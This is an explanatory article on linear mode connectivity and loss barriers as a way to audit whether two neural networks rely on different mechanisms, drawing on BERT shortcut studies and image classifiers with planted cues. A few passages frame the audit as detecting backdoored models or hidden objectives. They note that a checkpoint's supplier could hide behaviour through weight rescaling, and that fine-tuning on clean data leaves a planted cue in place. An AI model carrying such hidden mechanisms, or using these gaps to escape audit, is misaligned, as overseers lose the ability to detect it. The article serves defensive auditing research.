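# Using loss landscape connectivity to detect differences in how two models work

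## Loss barriers, connected models and what an auditor would want from them

Loss landscape connectivity is the study of the paths between trained neural networks. A network is stored as a long list of numbers, so two networks of the same design are two points in the same space, and researchers can measure how well the networks at points between them perform. Performance may stay steady along the whole path or drop sharply partway. Since 2022, some researchers have proposed treating a sharp drop as a sign that the two networks reach their answers in different ways.

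The proposal matters to anyone vetting a model because two checkpoints (networks saved at some point in training) can get the same score on ordinary tests and still work differently. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) starts with image classifiers. In most photograph collections, objects tend to appear against typical backgrounds, so one network can label a picture by the object's shape and another by its background. Both can do equally well until they are given an object in an unusual setting, such as a cow on a beach. The same concern applies to a model with a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, and to a model that has acquired a hidden objective in training. An auditor could test for a known trigger, but would like a comparison that doesn't require knowing in advance what to look for.

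In this literature, a network's mechanism is the way it reaches its answer. The word can mean either the input attributes the network relies on, such as shape or background, or the internal circuit that computes the answer.

### The line between two networks

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying, adding and applying a simple nonlinear function, layer after layer. The multipliers are its weights. Small image classifiers have a few hundred thousand weights, and large language models have many billions. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some set of data. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small downhill steps, each computed from a random handful of examples. The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting the loss as height above each point in weight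 space, which has one axis for every weight.

Given two networks of the same design with weights A and B, interpolation blends them weight by weight:

θ(a) = (1 − a)A + aB, for a between 0 and 1.

At a = 0 this is the network A, at a = 1 it is B, and at a = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. Nothing guarantees that the blend is any good, because a network's output does not depend on its weights in a linear way. The loss barrier measures how bad the blend gets. Writing L for the loss,

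barrier(A, B) = the maximum over a of L(θ(a)) − [(1 − a)L(A) + aL(B)].

The term in brackets is what the loss would be if it changed at a constant rate from one end of the path to the other, so the barrier is the largest rise above that value. This definition comes from *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021). An older version subtracts the mean of the two endpoint losses instead. The two versions agree when A and B have equal loss, as they roughly do on the auditor's ordinary tests, but can differ otherwise. If A has loss 0.2, B has loss 0.6 and the loss climbs in a straight line between them, the formula above gives a barrier of 0, while the mean version gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, even though the loss never rises above B's. Other papers report the rise in error rate or the drop in accuracy instead of the loss.

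Measuring a loss barrier takes little compute. Entezari and colleagues found that the midpoint alone gave nearly the same answer as a search over the whole line between two networks, so averaging their weights once and making one pass over the data is often enough. The same two networks can have no barrier on one dataset and a high one on another, so a barrier figure means little unless the reader knows which dataset was used.

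### Curved paths and straight ones

Two groups discovered low-loss paths between independently trained modern networks in early 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and first measured the error along the straight line between their trained weights. For VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the test error in the middle of the line reached 90%, the same as random guessing. For two networks of more recent design, the error peaked at 80% and 66%.

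They then allowed the path one bend. The bend is itself a set of weights, which they trained by repeatedly picking a random point on the path, computing the loss there, and shifting the bend slightly to lower it. Training loss and test error hardly changed along the resulting path of two straight segments. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same result with a technique from molecular physics that treats the path as a chain of points. The technique moves each point at right angles to the chain to lower its loss, and adds points wherever the loss between neighbours is still too high. They concluded that trained networks look more like points on one connected sheet of low loss than like the bottoms of separate valleys.

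Researchers call a trained, low-loss network a mode. Two modes are connected if a path, usually a curved one, joins them and the loss stays low along it. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended this work beyond image classification in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, building such paths between independently trained image generators and between models that match pictures with captions.

This generality is a drawback for an auditor, because a test that nearly every pair of networks passes cannot single out an unusual pair. The networks at the two ends of a curved path may also behave differently. Among the residual and densely connected networks that Draxler and colleagues joined, the sets of test images that two endpoints got wrong overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of the network at the start of a curve and one less than halfway along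 it worked as well as averaging those of the two endpoints, so the networks already differed usefully by that point. Finding a curved path also takes a lot of computation, with one run of the physics-based method needing about as much as training a network.

The straight line is a much harder test to pass. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the loss barrier on the line between them is near zero. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made this a standard measurement in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained each of several image networks for some number of steps, copied it, trained both copies to the end with the examples in different random orders, and measured the error along the line between the two trained copies. They counted a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. When they made the copies before any training,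 only the smallest network, which classified handwritten digits, had no barrier. For all the others, the error along the line rose to the level of guessing.

When the copies were made slightly later, the barrier disappeared. This happened once the copies had shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and about 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. Frankle and colleagues found the same barriers on two of the CIFAR-10 networks when they gave every copy a full-length training run after the split, so the effect in those networks isn't explained by late copies having less time to drift apart.

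A basin is a region of weight space in which a straight low-loss line joins any two points. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) defined the term formally. They required straight lines because curved low-loss paths join almost any two solutions, so allowing curves would put every network in the same basin. They also required the loss to be nearly constant inside the region and higher just outside it.

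### Why models with a common ancestor tend to be connected

Neyshabur and colleagues studied fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one large task (the pretrained base) is trained further on a smaller one. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet several times on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick sketches. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, but they did find one between two networks trained on the same task from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights.

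The likely reason is that a training run settles into a basin early. At the start, small random differences in the order of the examples can send two runs towards different basins. Later training only moves each run around within its basin. Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already settled, and it usually doesn't move the weights far. On the clip-art task, two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart in weight space, compared with 822 for two networks trained from random weights. This account describes what happens more than it explains why, and nobody has a general proof that covers networks of practical size.

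The fine-tuned copies also made similar mistakes and had similar internal features. In an early layer of the X-ray networks, their features scored 0.82 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.009 for two networks trained from scratch. This is limited evidence that connected networks share a mechanism, because a common pretrained base could produce both the similar features and the missing barrier without either one implying the other.

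An auditor therefore has to know where two checkpoints came from to interpret a barrier between them. A high barrier is normal between two networks trained separately from random weights. Entezari and colleagues measured a barrier of 0.90 between VGG-16 networks trained on handwritten digits, though the networks differed only in their random seeds and got fewer than 1% of test digits wrong. The barrier was 0.02 for networks with one hidden layer on the same digits, so depth alone can produce a barrier. Two fine-tuned copies of one base model normally have no barrier between them, so a high one calls for an explanation. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found high barriers between some fine-tuned text classifiers in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*.

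### Swapping two neurons

Part of the loss barrier between separately trained networks comes from the order in which their hidden units, or neurons, happen to be listed, which doesn't affect what the networks compute. Even a network with two hidden units can show this.

Let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units, relu(x) and relu(−x), computes the absolute value |x| by adding them. For x = 3 the units give 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they give 0 and 3, so the output is 3 in both cases. The network's incoming weights are (1, −1) and its outgoing weights are (1, 1).

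Swapping the two units changes the incoming weights to (−1, 1) and leaves the outgoing weights at (1, 1). The network still computes |x| for every input, but it is at a different point in weight space. Halfway along the straight line between the two points, the incoming weights are (0, 0), so both units and the network output 0 for every input. If the task is to compute |x|, the squared error at x = 1 or x = −1 is 0 at both ends of the line and 1 in the middle. A quarter of the way along, the output is half of |x| and the squared error is 0.25. The line therefore has a barrier of 1, even though the two networks compute the same function in the same way and differ only in the order of their units.

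Real networks allow a vast number of such swaps. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^55109 for ResNet-50. Nothing makes two training runs end up with the same ordering.

The remedy is to align the neurons (unrelated to alignment in AI safety) before interpolating. This means reordering B's hidden units to match A's, and reordering the connections into the next layer to compensate, so that B still computes the same function. In the small example, this undoes the swap and the barrier disappears. In a large network, nobody knows the right order in advance, and there are too many orders to try them all. Ainsworth and colleagues match units that respond similarly to the same inputs, or units with similar weights. They used a method of this kind to reduce the barrier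 between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 to zero. Entezari and colleagues had already conjectured that, if networks are wide enough, most solutions found by SGD share a single basin once the order of the units is accounted for. Researchers dispute how far that holds for modern networks.

A barrier that remains after alignment is hard for an auditor to interpret, because there may be no suitable ordering of the neurons or the search may have missed it. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, therefore do not count a failed search as evidence either way. Rescaling weights, like reordering neurons, can leave a network's function unchanged. For example, the |x| network gives the same output if both incoming weights are multiplied by 100 and both outgoing weights are divided by 100. But halfway between the original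 and this rescaled copy, the network outputs about 25.5 times |x|, and the error grows without limit as the scaling factor increases. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, prove that such unbounded barriers exist. Entezari and colleagues set rescaling aside because ordinary training tends to keep the layers in balance, but an auditor has less reason to do so when the checkpoint comes from someone with something to hide.

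The network at a = 0.5, the midpoint of the line, is the plain average of A and B. It is the simplest merged model, and people who merge models hope it will combine the abilities of both. A low barrier makes the average usable. More elaborate merging methods weight A and B unequally or treat different parts of the network differently.

### Two inferences

An auditor who has aligned the networks and measured the barrier might want to draw either of two conclusions:

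- **A barrier means different mechanisms.** This would let the auditor flag a suspicious model.
- **No barrier means the same mechanism.** This would let the auditor clear a model by comparing it with a trusted one.

Lubana and colleagues argue for using barriers to flag differences between models. They claim that two models with no low-loss line between them, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of the units, must rely on different attributes of the input. Allowing for symmetries is essential, as the |x| network shows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this claim a conjecture in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. They say more cautiously that a barrier suggests the mechanisms differ, and that the absence of one does not guarantee they are the same.

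An auditor can wrongly clear a model because there is no loss barrier, even in a case simpler than |x|. Suppose a task has two input numbers, one for the object's shape and one for its background, and both always equal the right answer in the ordinary data. Network A outputs the shape number, with weights (1, 0). Network B outputs the background number, with weights (0, 1). Blending their weights in any proportion gives a network that outputs a weighted average of two equal numbers, which is the right answer, so the loss is zero along the whole line between A and B. But A and B rely on different attributes, so when a picture has a misleading background, B will be wrong and A will be right.

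Inferring that two models share a mechanism because there is no barrier between them is logically independent of inferring that they use different mechanisms because there is one, so evidence for one inference may not support the other. Many experiments in this field build two networks that differ in a known way and then look for a barrier. Finding one supports the idea that different mechanisms produce barriers, which is equivalent to saying that no barrier means the same mechanism. It doesn't show that a barrier means different mechanisms. Testing that requires checking whether barriers also appear between networks that share a mechanism.

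## Text classifiers that learned different shortcuts from the same data

Juneja and colleagues compared text classifiers from repeated runs of the same fine-tuning recipe, which was not designed to make them differ. They measured the barriers between the classifiers on ordinary data and checked whether these corresponded to differences in behaviour. In this study, a model's mechanism means the features of the text it relies on, such as the words two sentences share.

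All the classifiers started from BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights that Google released in 2018. Fine-tuning BERT as a classifier adds a final layer, the classification head, which turns BERT's internal features into a label. The random seed sets the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The training runs differed only in these two things on two of the three tasks, and only in the order of the examples on the third.

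### The tasks and the tests for shortcuts

The first task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". The training data, MNLI, contains about 433,000 sentence pairs. A model can get many of them right with the shortcut of answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. This shortcut gives a yes for both examples above, which is wrong for the second.

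McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced a test set called HANS to catch models that do this. One HANS-style pair is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow. HANS covers three shortcuts:

- **Lexical overlap:** answering yes if all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, in any order.
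- **Subsequence:** answering yes if the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, as "the lawyer slept" is in "The doctor near the lawyer slept".
- **Constituent:** answering yes if the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, as "the doctor slept" is in "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left".

Juneja and colleagues scored models only on the HANS pairs where the right answer is no, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores 0% and one that guesses at random scores 50%.

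The 100 MNLI models came from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. On ordinary MNLI examples, their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On sentence pairs where the subject and object swap places, like the doctor and the lawyer, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that the loss surface has many low points that are equally attractive to training, so which one a run reaches depends on chance.

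For the second task, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of about 400,000 question pairs labeled as duplicates or not. The matching diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, was made by scrambling the words of such questions. "How do I fly from Delhi to Rome?" and "How do I fly from Rome to Delhi?" would be such a pair, with the same words but different meanings.

The third task, CoLA, is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. For example, a model should accept "Betsy buttered the toast" and reject "Betsy buttered at the toast." Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 models on CoLA and tested them on sentences from linguistics papers not used in the training data.

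### The five best and the five worst

Juneja and colleagues ranked the MNLI models by their accuracy on the lexical-overlap part of HANS and took the five best and the five worst. They measured the loss on 512 MNLI validation examples at steps of one tenth along the straight line between each pair. There was generally no barrier between two of the best models or between two of the worst, but the loss usually rose between one of the best and one of the worst.

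These models had a common ancestor but did not all share a basin, unlike the fine-tuned image classifiers of Neyshabur and colleagues. The order of the neurons is unlikely to explain the barriers. When the matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues was applied within BERT's attention heads, it left every neuron in place, although such a search can miss a better ordering.

The barriers are also modest. The gaps that Juneja and colleagues plot for pairs of MNLI models reach about 0.16, whereas guessing evenly among MNLI's three labels gives a loss of about 1.10. A blend of two models from different groups is therefore somewhat worse than either but still works, so someone who looked only for a collapse in performance would miss the difference.

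### The convexity gap

To compare all 100 models, Juneja and colleagues used a measure they call the convexity gap. It is the largest loss barrier on any stretch of the line between two models:

gap(A, B) = the maximum over b and c of barrier(θ(b), θ(c)), for b and c between 0 and 1.

The barrier and the convexity gap can differ when the loss dips below its values at the ends. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at A, 0.3 a quarter of the way along, 0.5 at the midpoint, 0.3 at three quarters and 0.5 at B. The barrier is 0, because the loss never rises above 0.5. But the stretch between the two dips starts and ends at 0.3 and reaches 0.5 in the middle, so the convexity gap is 0.2. The gap can never be smaller than the barrier, because the whole line counts as one of the stretches.

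A blend of two fine-tuned models often has a lower loss than either model. A hump between two dips therefore suggests that A and B are in separate low-loss regions, even if the loss at the hump is no higher than at A or B.

Averaging a group of models can raise the loss even when the gap between every pair is small. Juneja and colleagues mapped the loss on the plane through three models and found a slight rise in the middle, even when all three came from the same group.

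### Sorting 100 models without the diagnostic set

Juneja and colleagues calculated the convexity gap for every pair of models, then grouped the models with spectral clustering. This method treats the gaps as distances, represents the models as points with small gaps placing them close together, and splits the points into groups. On MNLI, it produced clusters of 88 and 12 models without using any HANS data.

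Juneja and colleagues then scored each model's position between the clusters as its distance from one cluster's centre minus its distance from the other's. The absolute correlation between this score and accuracy on the lexical-overlap test was 0.67, so the score accounts for about 45% of the variation in accuracy among the models. When they calculated the convexity gaps from the training loss instead of the validation loss, the correlation was 0.70, so the method doesn't need held-out data. When they used the ordinary loss barrier instead of the convexity gap, the correlation fell to 0.50.

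Sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss can rise when the weights move slightly, accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the lexical-overlap score (a correlation of 0.24). It was a rival explanation because researchers have long suspected that models in flat regions generalise better, and a barrier might appear just because the shortcut-reliant models sit in narrow minima.

Models in the larger cluster also used shortcuts, so they would be a flawed trusted reference for an auditor. Their average accuracy on the lexical-overlap test was 30.1%, compared with 9.6% for the smaller cluster, both well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The larger cluster tended to do worse than the smaller one on the constituent test. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger cluster use grammatical structure, sometimes wrongly, while those in the smaller cluster treat a sentence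 as an unordered bag of words.

Juneja and colleagues tested whether the shortcut-reliant models just needed more training by comparing the QQP models at 15,000 steps, 25,000 steps and the end of training at 34,110 steps. Some models near the boundary drifted into the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. Researchers could therefore potentially predict a model's shortcut partway through fine-tuning, at least for a model well inside a cluster.

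### Whether the barriers track shortcuts

The two clusters also differ on ordinary test data, which complicates the result. The table shows the cluster averages, with standard deviations in brackets, and the absolute correlation between each score and a model's position between the clusters. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses duplicates or reports false ones.

| Models | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Correlation |
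|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) | 0.74 |
| MNLI | HANS lexical overlap, accuracy | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) | 0.67 |
| QQP | Ordinary QQP, F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) | 0.86 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) | 0.64 |

On both tasks, a model's position is more closely related to its ordinary score than to its score on the diagnostic set. The smaller clusters might therefore just contain training runs that went slightly worse. Juneja and colleagues offer two replies for MNLI. The first is that the clusters overlap less on HANS. The best model in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS, but only 1.0 below it on MNLI. This is weak evidence, because the averages of the two clusters are further apart on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on HANS (1.9).

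Their stronger second reply is that models that avoid the constituent shortcut tend to do worse on ordinary MNLI, so the clusters can't be ranked simply from better to worse. The two explanations can also both be true, since a model that ignores word order should get a few ordinary examples wrong as a result. Part of the high correlation with ordinary scores may also arise because Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps and the scores on the same validation sets.

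The QQP evidence is weaker. The clusters differ by only 0.012 on PAWS-QQP, and Juneja and colleagues accept that word scrambling may not correctly describe how they differ.

CoLA comes closest to the auditor's problem, in which ordinary scores don't reveal how models differ. One of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial gaps. Its ordinary score was almost the same as the average of the others (0.600 against 0.601, on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it had the best score on sentences from unfamiliar papers (0.576 against an average of 0.537). The barrier therefore identified an unusually good model. This is only one model, though, and the test doesn't show which feature of the sentences it used differently.

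Straight-line distance between models in weight space is another alternative to the convexity gap, and calculating it doesn't require running the models. On MNLI, clusters based on distance had a correlation of 0.60 with the lexical-overlap score, slightly lower than for the gap. On QQP, distance did better, with a correlation of 0.85 with the PAWS-QQP score, compared with 0.64 for the gap. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that distance may be the property most closely tied to a model's shortcut, with the basins only forcing models apart.

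The clusters also reveal little about the subsequence shortcut. Juneja and colleagues take this as a sign that the clusters reflect the use of grammar rather than awareness of word position. But nearly all the models relied on this shortcut, with accuracies mostly around 5% to 10%, so there was little difference between them for any comparison to detect.

Even for lexical overlap, models in the same cluster can behave quite differently. The larger cluster has a standard deviation of 11 points, so one typical member might score 20% and another 40%. The absence of a barrier therefore rules out at most some differences in behaviour. There is better evidence for the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues that a barrier means different mechanisms. Here the barriers appeared between models that nobody had built to differ, and they mostly separated models that behaved differently.

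### Shortcut reliance along a curved path

The two groups are still connected if the path can bend. Juneja and colleagues used Garipov and colleagues' method to train a path of several straight segments between a shortcut-reliant MNLI model and one that did better on HANS. They found such paths easily, and the ordinary MNLI loss stayed nearly constant along them.

The loss on the HANS lexical-overlap test rose to a peak along the curved path, so some of the models in between relied heavily on the shortcut even though their ordinary loss stayed flat. On the straight line, the ordinary loss peaked but the HANS loss had no matching peak. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the connected region of low loss contains many models that rely on the shortcut, and that training sometimes finds better ones anyway. An auditor therefore can't treat a flat loss along a curved path as evidence that the mechanism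 stays the same along it.

Along the straight line between two shortcut-reliant models, the HANS loss fell well below its value at either end. Their basin therefore contains models with lower HANS loss than the ones training produced, although the lower loss did not consistently bring higher accuracy.

### Other training recipes and model sizes

The split into two clusters depends on the model and how it was trained. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but had much more pretraining. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, they found barriers about as large as BERT's but no clear clusters. Its lexical-overlap scores were also much higher, mostly between about 70% and 80%. The presence of barriers without a clear split in behaviour counts against reading every barrier as a sign of a different shortcut.

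The clusters also largely disappeared from BERT when Juneja and colleagues trained the classification head alone before fine-tuning the whole network. The gaps shrank, and the HANS scores shifted only slightly. Starting with a random head may be partly why runs end up in different basins. Training the head alone is a problem with a single basin, so it gives every run a similar start.

The link between barriers and shortcuts also depends on model size. In the published version of the study, Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI comparison with four sizes of BERT, choosing the models that did best, worst and in the middle on HANS at each size. The smallest models had barriers both between and within all the groups, and the largest had essentially none. Barriers corresponded to differences in shortcuts only at the sizes in between. They don't report how much the largest models differed on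 HANS, so it isn't clear whether those models learned similar shortcuts or learned different ones without barriers between them.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues re-examined the same 100 MNLI models with two other methods in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). They built hybrids from the ten best and ten worst models on the lexical-overlap test, feeding the early layers of one model directly into the later layers of another. Combining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy on MNLI, but combining models from different groups reduced it significantly once the first model supplied more than about three quarters of the layers. When they compared the models' internal features directly, they also found the difference in the later layers.

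These results show that the two groups differ inside the network and where they differ, which a barrier can't show. They are not an independent replication, because they use the same models. Brown and colleagues also used HANS to choose their groups and did not try to recover the groups without it.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, confirmed with other models that small random changes during fine-tuning can lead to different basins. They made two copies of a model, slightly changed the weights of one at random, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Earlier and larger changes produced higher barriers in BERT models on several language tasks and in OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. They did not test for shortcuts. They also found little or no correlation between barriers and distance in the fine-tuned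 language models, so measuring distance cannot replace measuring the barrier.

The effect of longer pretraining is unsettled. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM*, a LessWrong post, argues that fine-tuning runs agree more when the base model has trained for longer, and cites RoBERTa as a model whose runs are connected. That misdescribes the finding of Juneja and colleagues, who saw barriers but no clusters. In a student project, *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, Thaman found smaller gaps for RoBERTa than for BERT, but used only two seeds per model. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes raised the barriers, and that the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers on two of their BERT tasks.

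Larger language models may have wider basins. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they tolerate larger random changes to their weights before their abilities collapse. This fits the finding that barriers disappear in the largest BERT models. If the pattern holds generally, two fine-tuned copies of a large model could rely on different shortcuts and still have no barrier between them.

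*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) reports mixed results from a related test. It compares adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a fixed base model, trained in English with adapters trained in other languages. On language inference and question answering, the English adapter worked in the other languages, and there was no barrier between it and the adapters trained in them. On mathematics, the connection did not hold. This supports a link between connectivity and generalisation, but the adapters differed in training language as well as seed.

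No published study appears to have repeated the shortcut test on larger language models, though seeds still affect how such models behave. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds that the seed changes both overall scores and the answers to individual test questions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion weights had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 after the same fine-tuning, depending on the seed. Measuring the barriers between such runs would show whether the method can detect a safety difference that nobody introduced deliberately.

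## Image classifiers trained to rely on a planted cue

Juneja and colleagues had to infer from test scores which shortcut each text classifier had learned. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana and colleagues planted the shortcut themselves by adding an artificial cue to ordinary photographs. They therefore knew which attribute of the picture each network relied on and could change that attribute alone. This allows a cleaner test of whether loss barriers separate networks that use different mechanisms, although the planted shortcuts are much cruder than real ones.

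In this study, a network's mechanism is the set of input attributes it relies on, so two networks can share a mechanism even if their internal features look quite different.

### From one changed attribute to a shared mechanism

The definitions assume that each picture and its label are generated from a list of hidden settings z1, z2, ..., zm, called latent variables. One setting might fix the object's shape and another the background. Lubana and colleagues also assume that the settings vary independently and that all of them can be recovered from the picture.

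A unit intervention sets one latent variable to a chosen value and leaves the others unchanged. To apply it to an existing picture, one recovers the latent variables' values from the picture, changes that one value and generates a new picture from the result. The new picture is a counterfactual, such as the same cow in the same pose on a beach instead of in a field. Applying the intervention to every picture in a dataset D, while keeping the original labels, produces a counterfactual dataset.

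A network with weights θ is invariant to interventions on zi if they leave its loss unchanged on average:

L(D; θ) = the average over v of L(D with zi set to v; θ).

A network that labels cows by their shape passes this test for the background and fails it for the shape.

Given a fixed list of interventions, let I(θ) be the set of interventions that network θ is invariant to. Two networks θ1 and θ2 are mechanistically similar if I(θ1) = I(θ2). They may still classify individual pictures differently.

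This definition is coarse. A network that relies slightly on the background and one that relies on it heavily both fail the background test, so they count as similar if their other test results match. The result also depends on which attributes are listed, because two networks can differ in their response to an unlisted one.

Lubana and colleagues argue that testing the attributes one at a time is enough, since a network invariant to two interventions separately must be invariant to both together. Their proof needs the invariance to hold on every possible input, but the definition requires it only on the dataset. A network with redundant inputs can therefore pass each separate test and still fail a joint one. Suppose three input numbers always equal the right answer in the data, and a network outputs their median. For the input (3, 3, 3), it outputs 3. If an auditor changes any single number,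 as in (9, 3, 3), the output is still 3, so the network seems to rely on none of them. Changing two numbers, as in (9, 8, 3), changes the output to 8.

The last definition counts two networks as mechanistically connected along a path if that path has no barrier on any of the counterfactual datasets. This is meant to ensure that every network along the path has the same invariances. The published wording also requires both networks to have low loss on every counterfactual dataset. Taken literally, that excludes even two identical copies of a network that relies on a cue. In an earlier draft, Lubana and colleagues required only that the loss not increase along the path, which fits their experiments better.

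### Boxes, colours and pictures of clothes

Lubana and colleagues planted cues in three sets of images:

- **CIFAR-10 with a box:** a box of 3 by 3 pixels in each photograph, with its position depending on which of the ten classes the photograph belongs to.
- **CIFAR-100 with a coloured box:** the same idea for a hundred classes numbered with two digits, where the first digit sets the box's colour and the second its position.
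- **Dominoes:** a CIFAR-10 photograph joined to a picture of an item of clothing from another collection, Fashion-MNIST, with each class of photograph always paired with the same class of clothing.

All these cues are far easier to recognise than a cat or a lorry. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to use the simplest feature that works, which is known as simplicity bias, so they come to rely on the cue. Lubana and colleagues varied the share of training images that carried it. When every image had the cue, the networks used only the cue to classify the photographs. Networks trained without cues did not use the cue when it appeared later.

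Four versions of the test images then show what a network relies on. The table describes the CIFAR-10 case for two idealised networks, one that uses only the box and one that uses only the photograph. Random guessing among the ten classes gives 10% accuracy.

| Test set | What changes | Uses only the box | Uses only the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | Nothing | Near 100% | Its usual accuracy |
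| Without cue | The box disappears | About 10% | Its usual accuracy |
| Cue randomised | The box moves to a random position | About 10% | Its usual accuracy |
| Image randomised | Another photograph replaces the original, but the box stays | Near 100% | About 10% |

In the last row, the correct answer is still the class that the box indicates, but the photograph is no longer related to it. A high score there is therefore a bad sign, because it means the model is relying on the box.

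### Curved paths between cue-reliant and cue-free networks

Lubana and colleagues trained two standard image networks, VGG-13 and ResNet-18, on data with cues and on data without them. They then looked for paths between a cue-reliant network A and a cue-free network B. Besides the straight line, they tried a quadratic curve:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)M + t²B, for t between 0 and 1.

M is a third set of weights that pulls the curve to one side. They trained it by Garipov and colleagues' method.

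They easily found quadratic curves with low loss between the networks. The straight line had a barrier, even after they aligned the neurons with Ainsworth and colleagues' activation-matching method. Loss along a curve was low only on the kind of data used to train the curve. Accuracy on the counterfactual test sets changed along the curve, so the networks on it did not all rely on the same attribute. Juneja and colleagues saw much the same on curved paths between text classifiers.

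It is unsurprising that some low-loss path exists. Lubana and colleagues derive this from an earlier theorem, which holds under certain conditions on the network's activation function. If every layer has at least one more neuron than it needs to fit the data perfectly, a continuous path of zero loss joins any two perfect solutions. The proof does not depend on which attributes the solutions use, so it applies even when one network relies on shape and the other on background.

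### Fine-tuning that leaves the cue in place

In the second experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with cues, then fine-tuned them for 100 passes over images without cues. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and measured accuracy along the straight line from each original network to its fine-tuned version.

With a small or medium learning rate, there was no barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks on images with cues, and the two responded similarly to the counterfactual test sets. The fine-tuned network still relied on the cue, even though none of the fine-tuning images contained it. Relying on the cue does not increase the loss on images without it, so fine-tuning on those images did not train the network to stop.

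Fine-tuning with a large learning rate produced a loss barrier, and the fine-tuned network ignored the cue. But large steps also damage the useful features the network has learned, so this is close to training from scratch. When Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned this way with only a small set of clean images, accuracy on ordinary photographs was often poor.

A barrier also appeared, even at small learning rates, when every image in the original training data had carried the cue. Such a network had learned nothing about the photographs, so it had to learn a new mechanism once the boxes were gone.

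Fine-tuning a model on good data can therefore fail to remove an unwanted mechanism, and testing the model on good data won't reveal that the mechanism is still there.

### Conjecture 1 and its converse

From these experiments, Lubana and colleagues propose (as Conjecture 1) that two networks with near-zero loss on a dataset D are mechanistically dissimilar if the straight line between their parameters has a loss barrier on D that no architectural symmetry, such as reordering the neurons, can remove.

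Equivalently, by contraposition, if θ1 and θ2 both have near-zero loss on D and are mechanistically similar, then the straight line between them has no barrier on D once the symmetries are accounted for. Determining which symmetries must be accounted for is a separate difficulty.

Conjecture 1 rules out only mechanistically similar networks with a barrier between them, but it allows dissimilar networks to be connected. To clear a model, an auditor would therefore need the converse, that connected networks are mechanistically similar.

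In an earlier workshop abstract, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) made the stronger claim that "linearly-connected modes are mechanistically similar". By 2023 they had adopted the weaker position, writing that their claims "do not preclude" a straight low-loss line between dissimilar models. But parts of the 2023 paper still reflect the older view. Some captions in the appendix describe connected networks as mechanistically similar, and the summary table marks dissimilar networks as not linearly connected, with an asterisk for exceptions described as "primarily theoretical".

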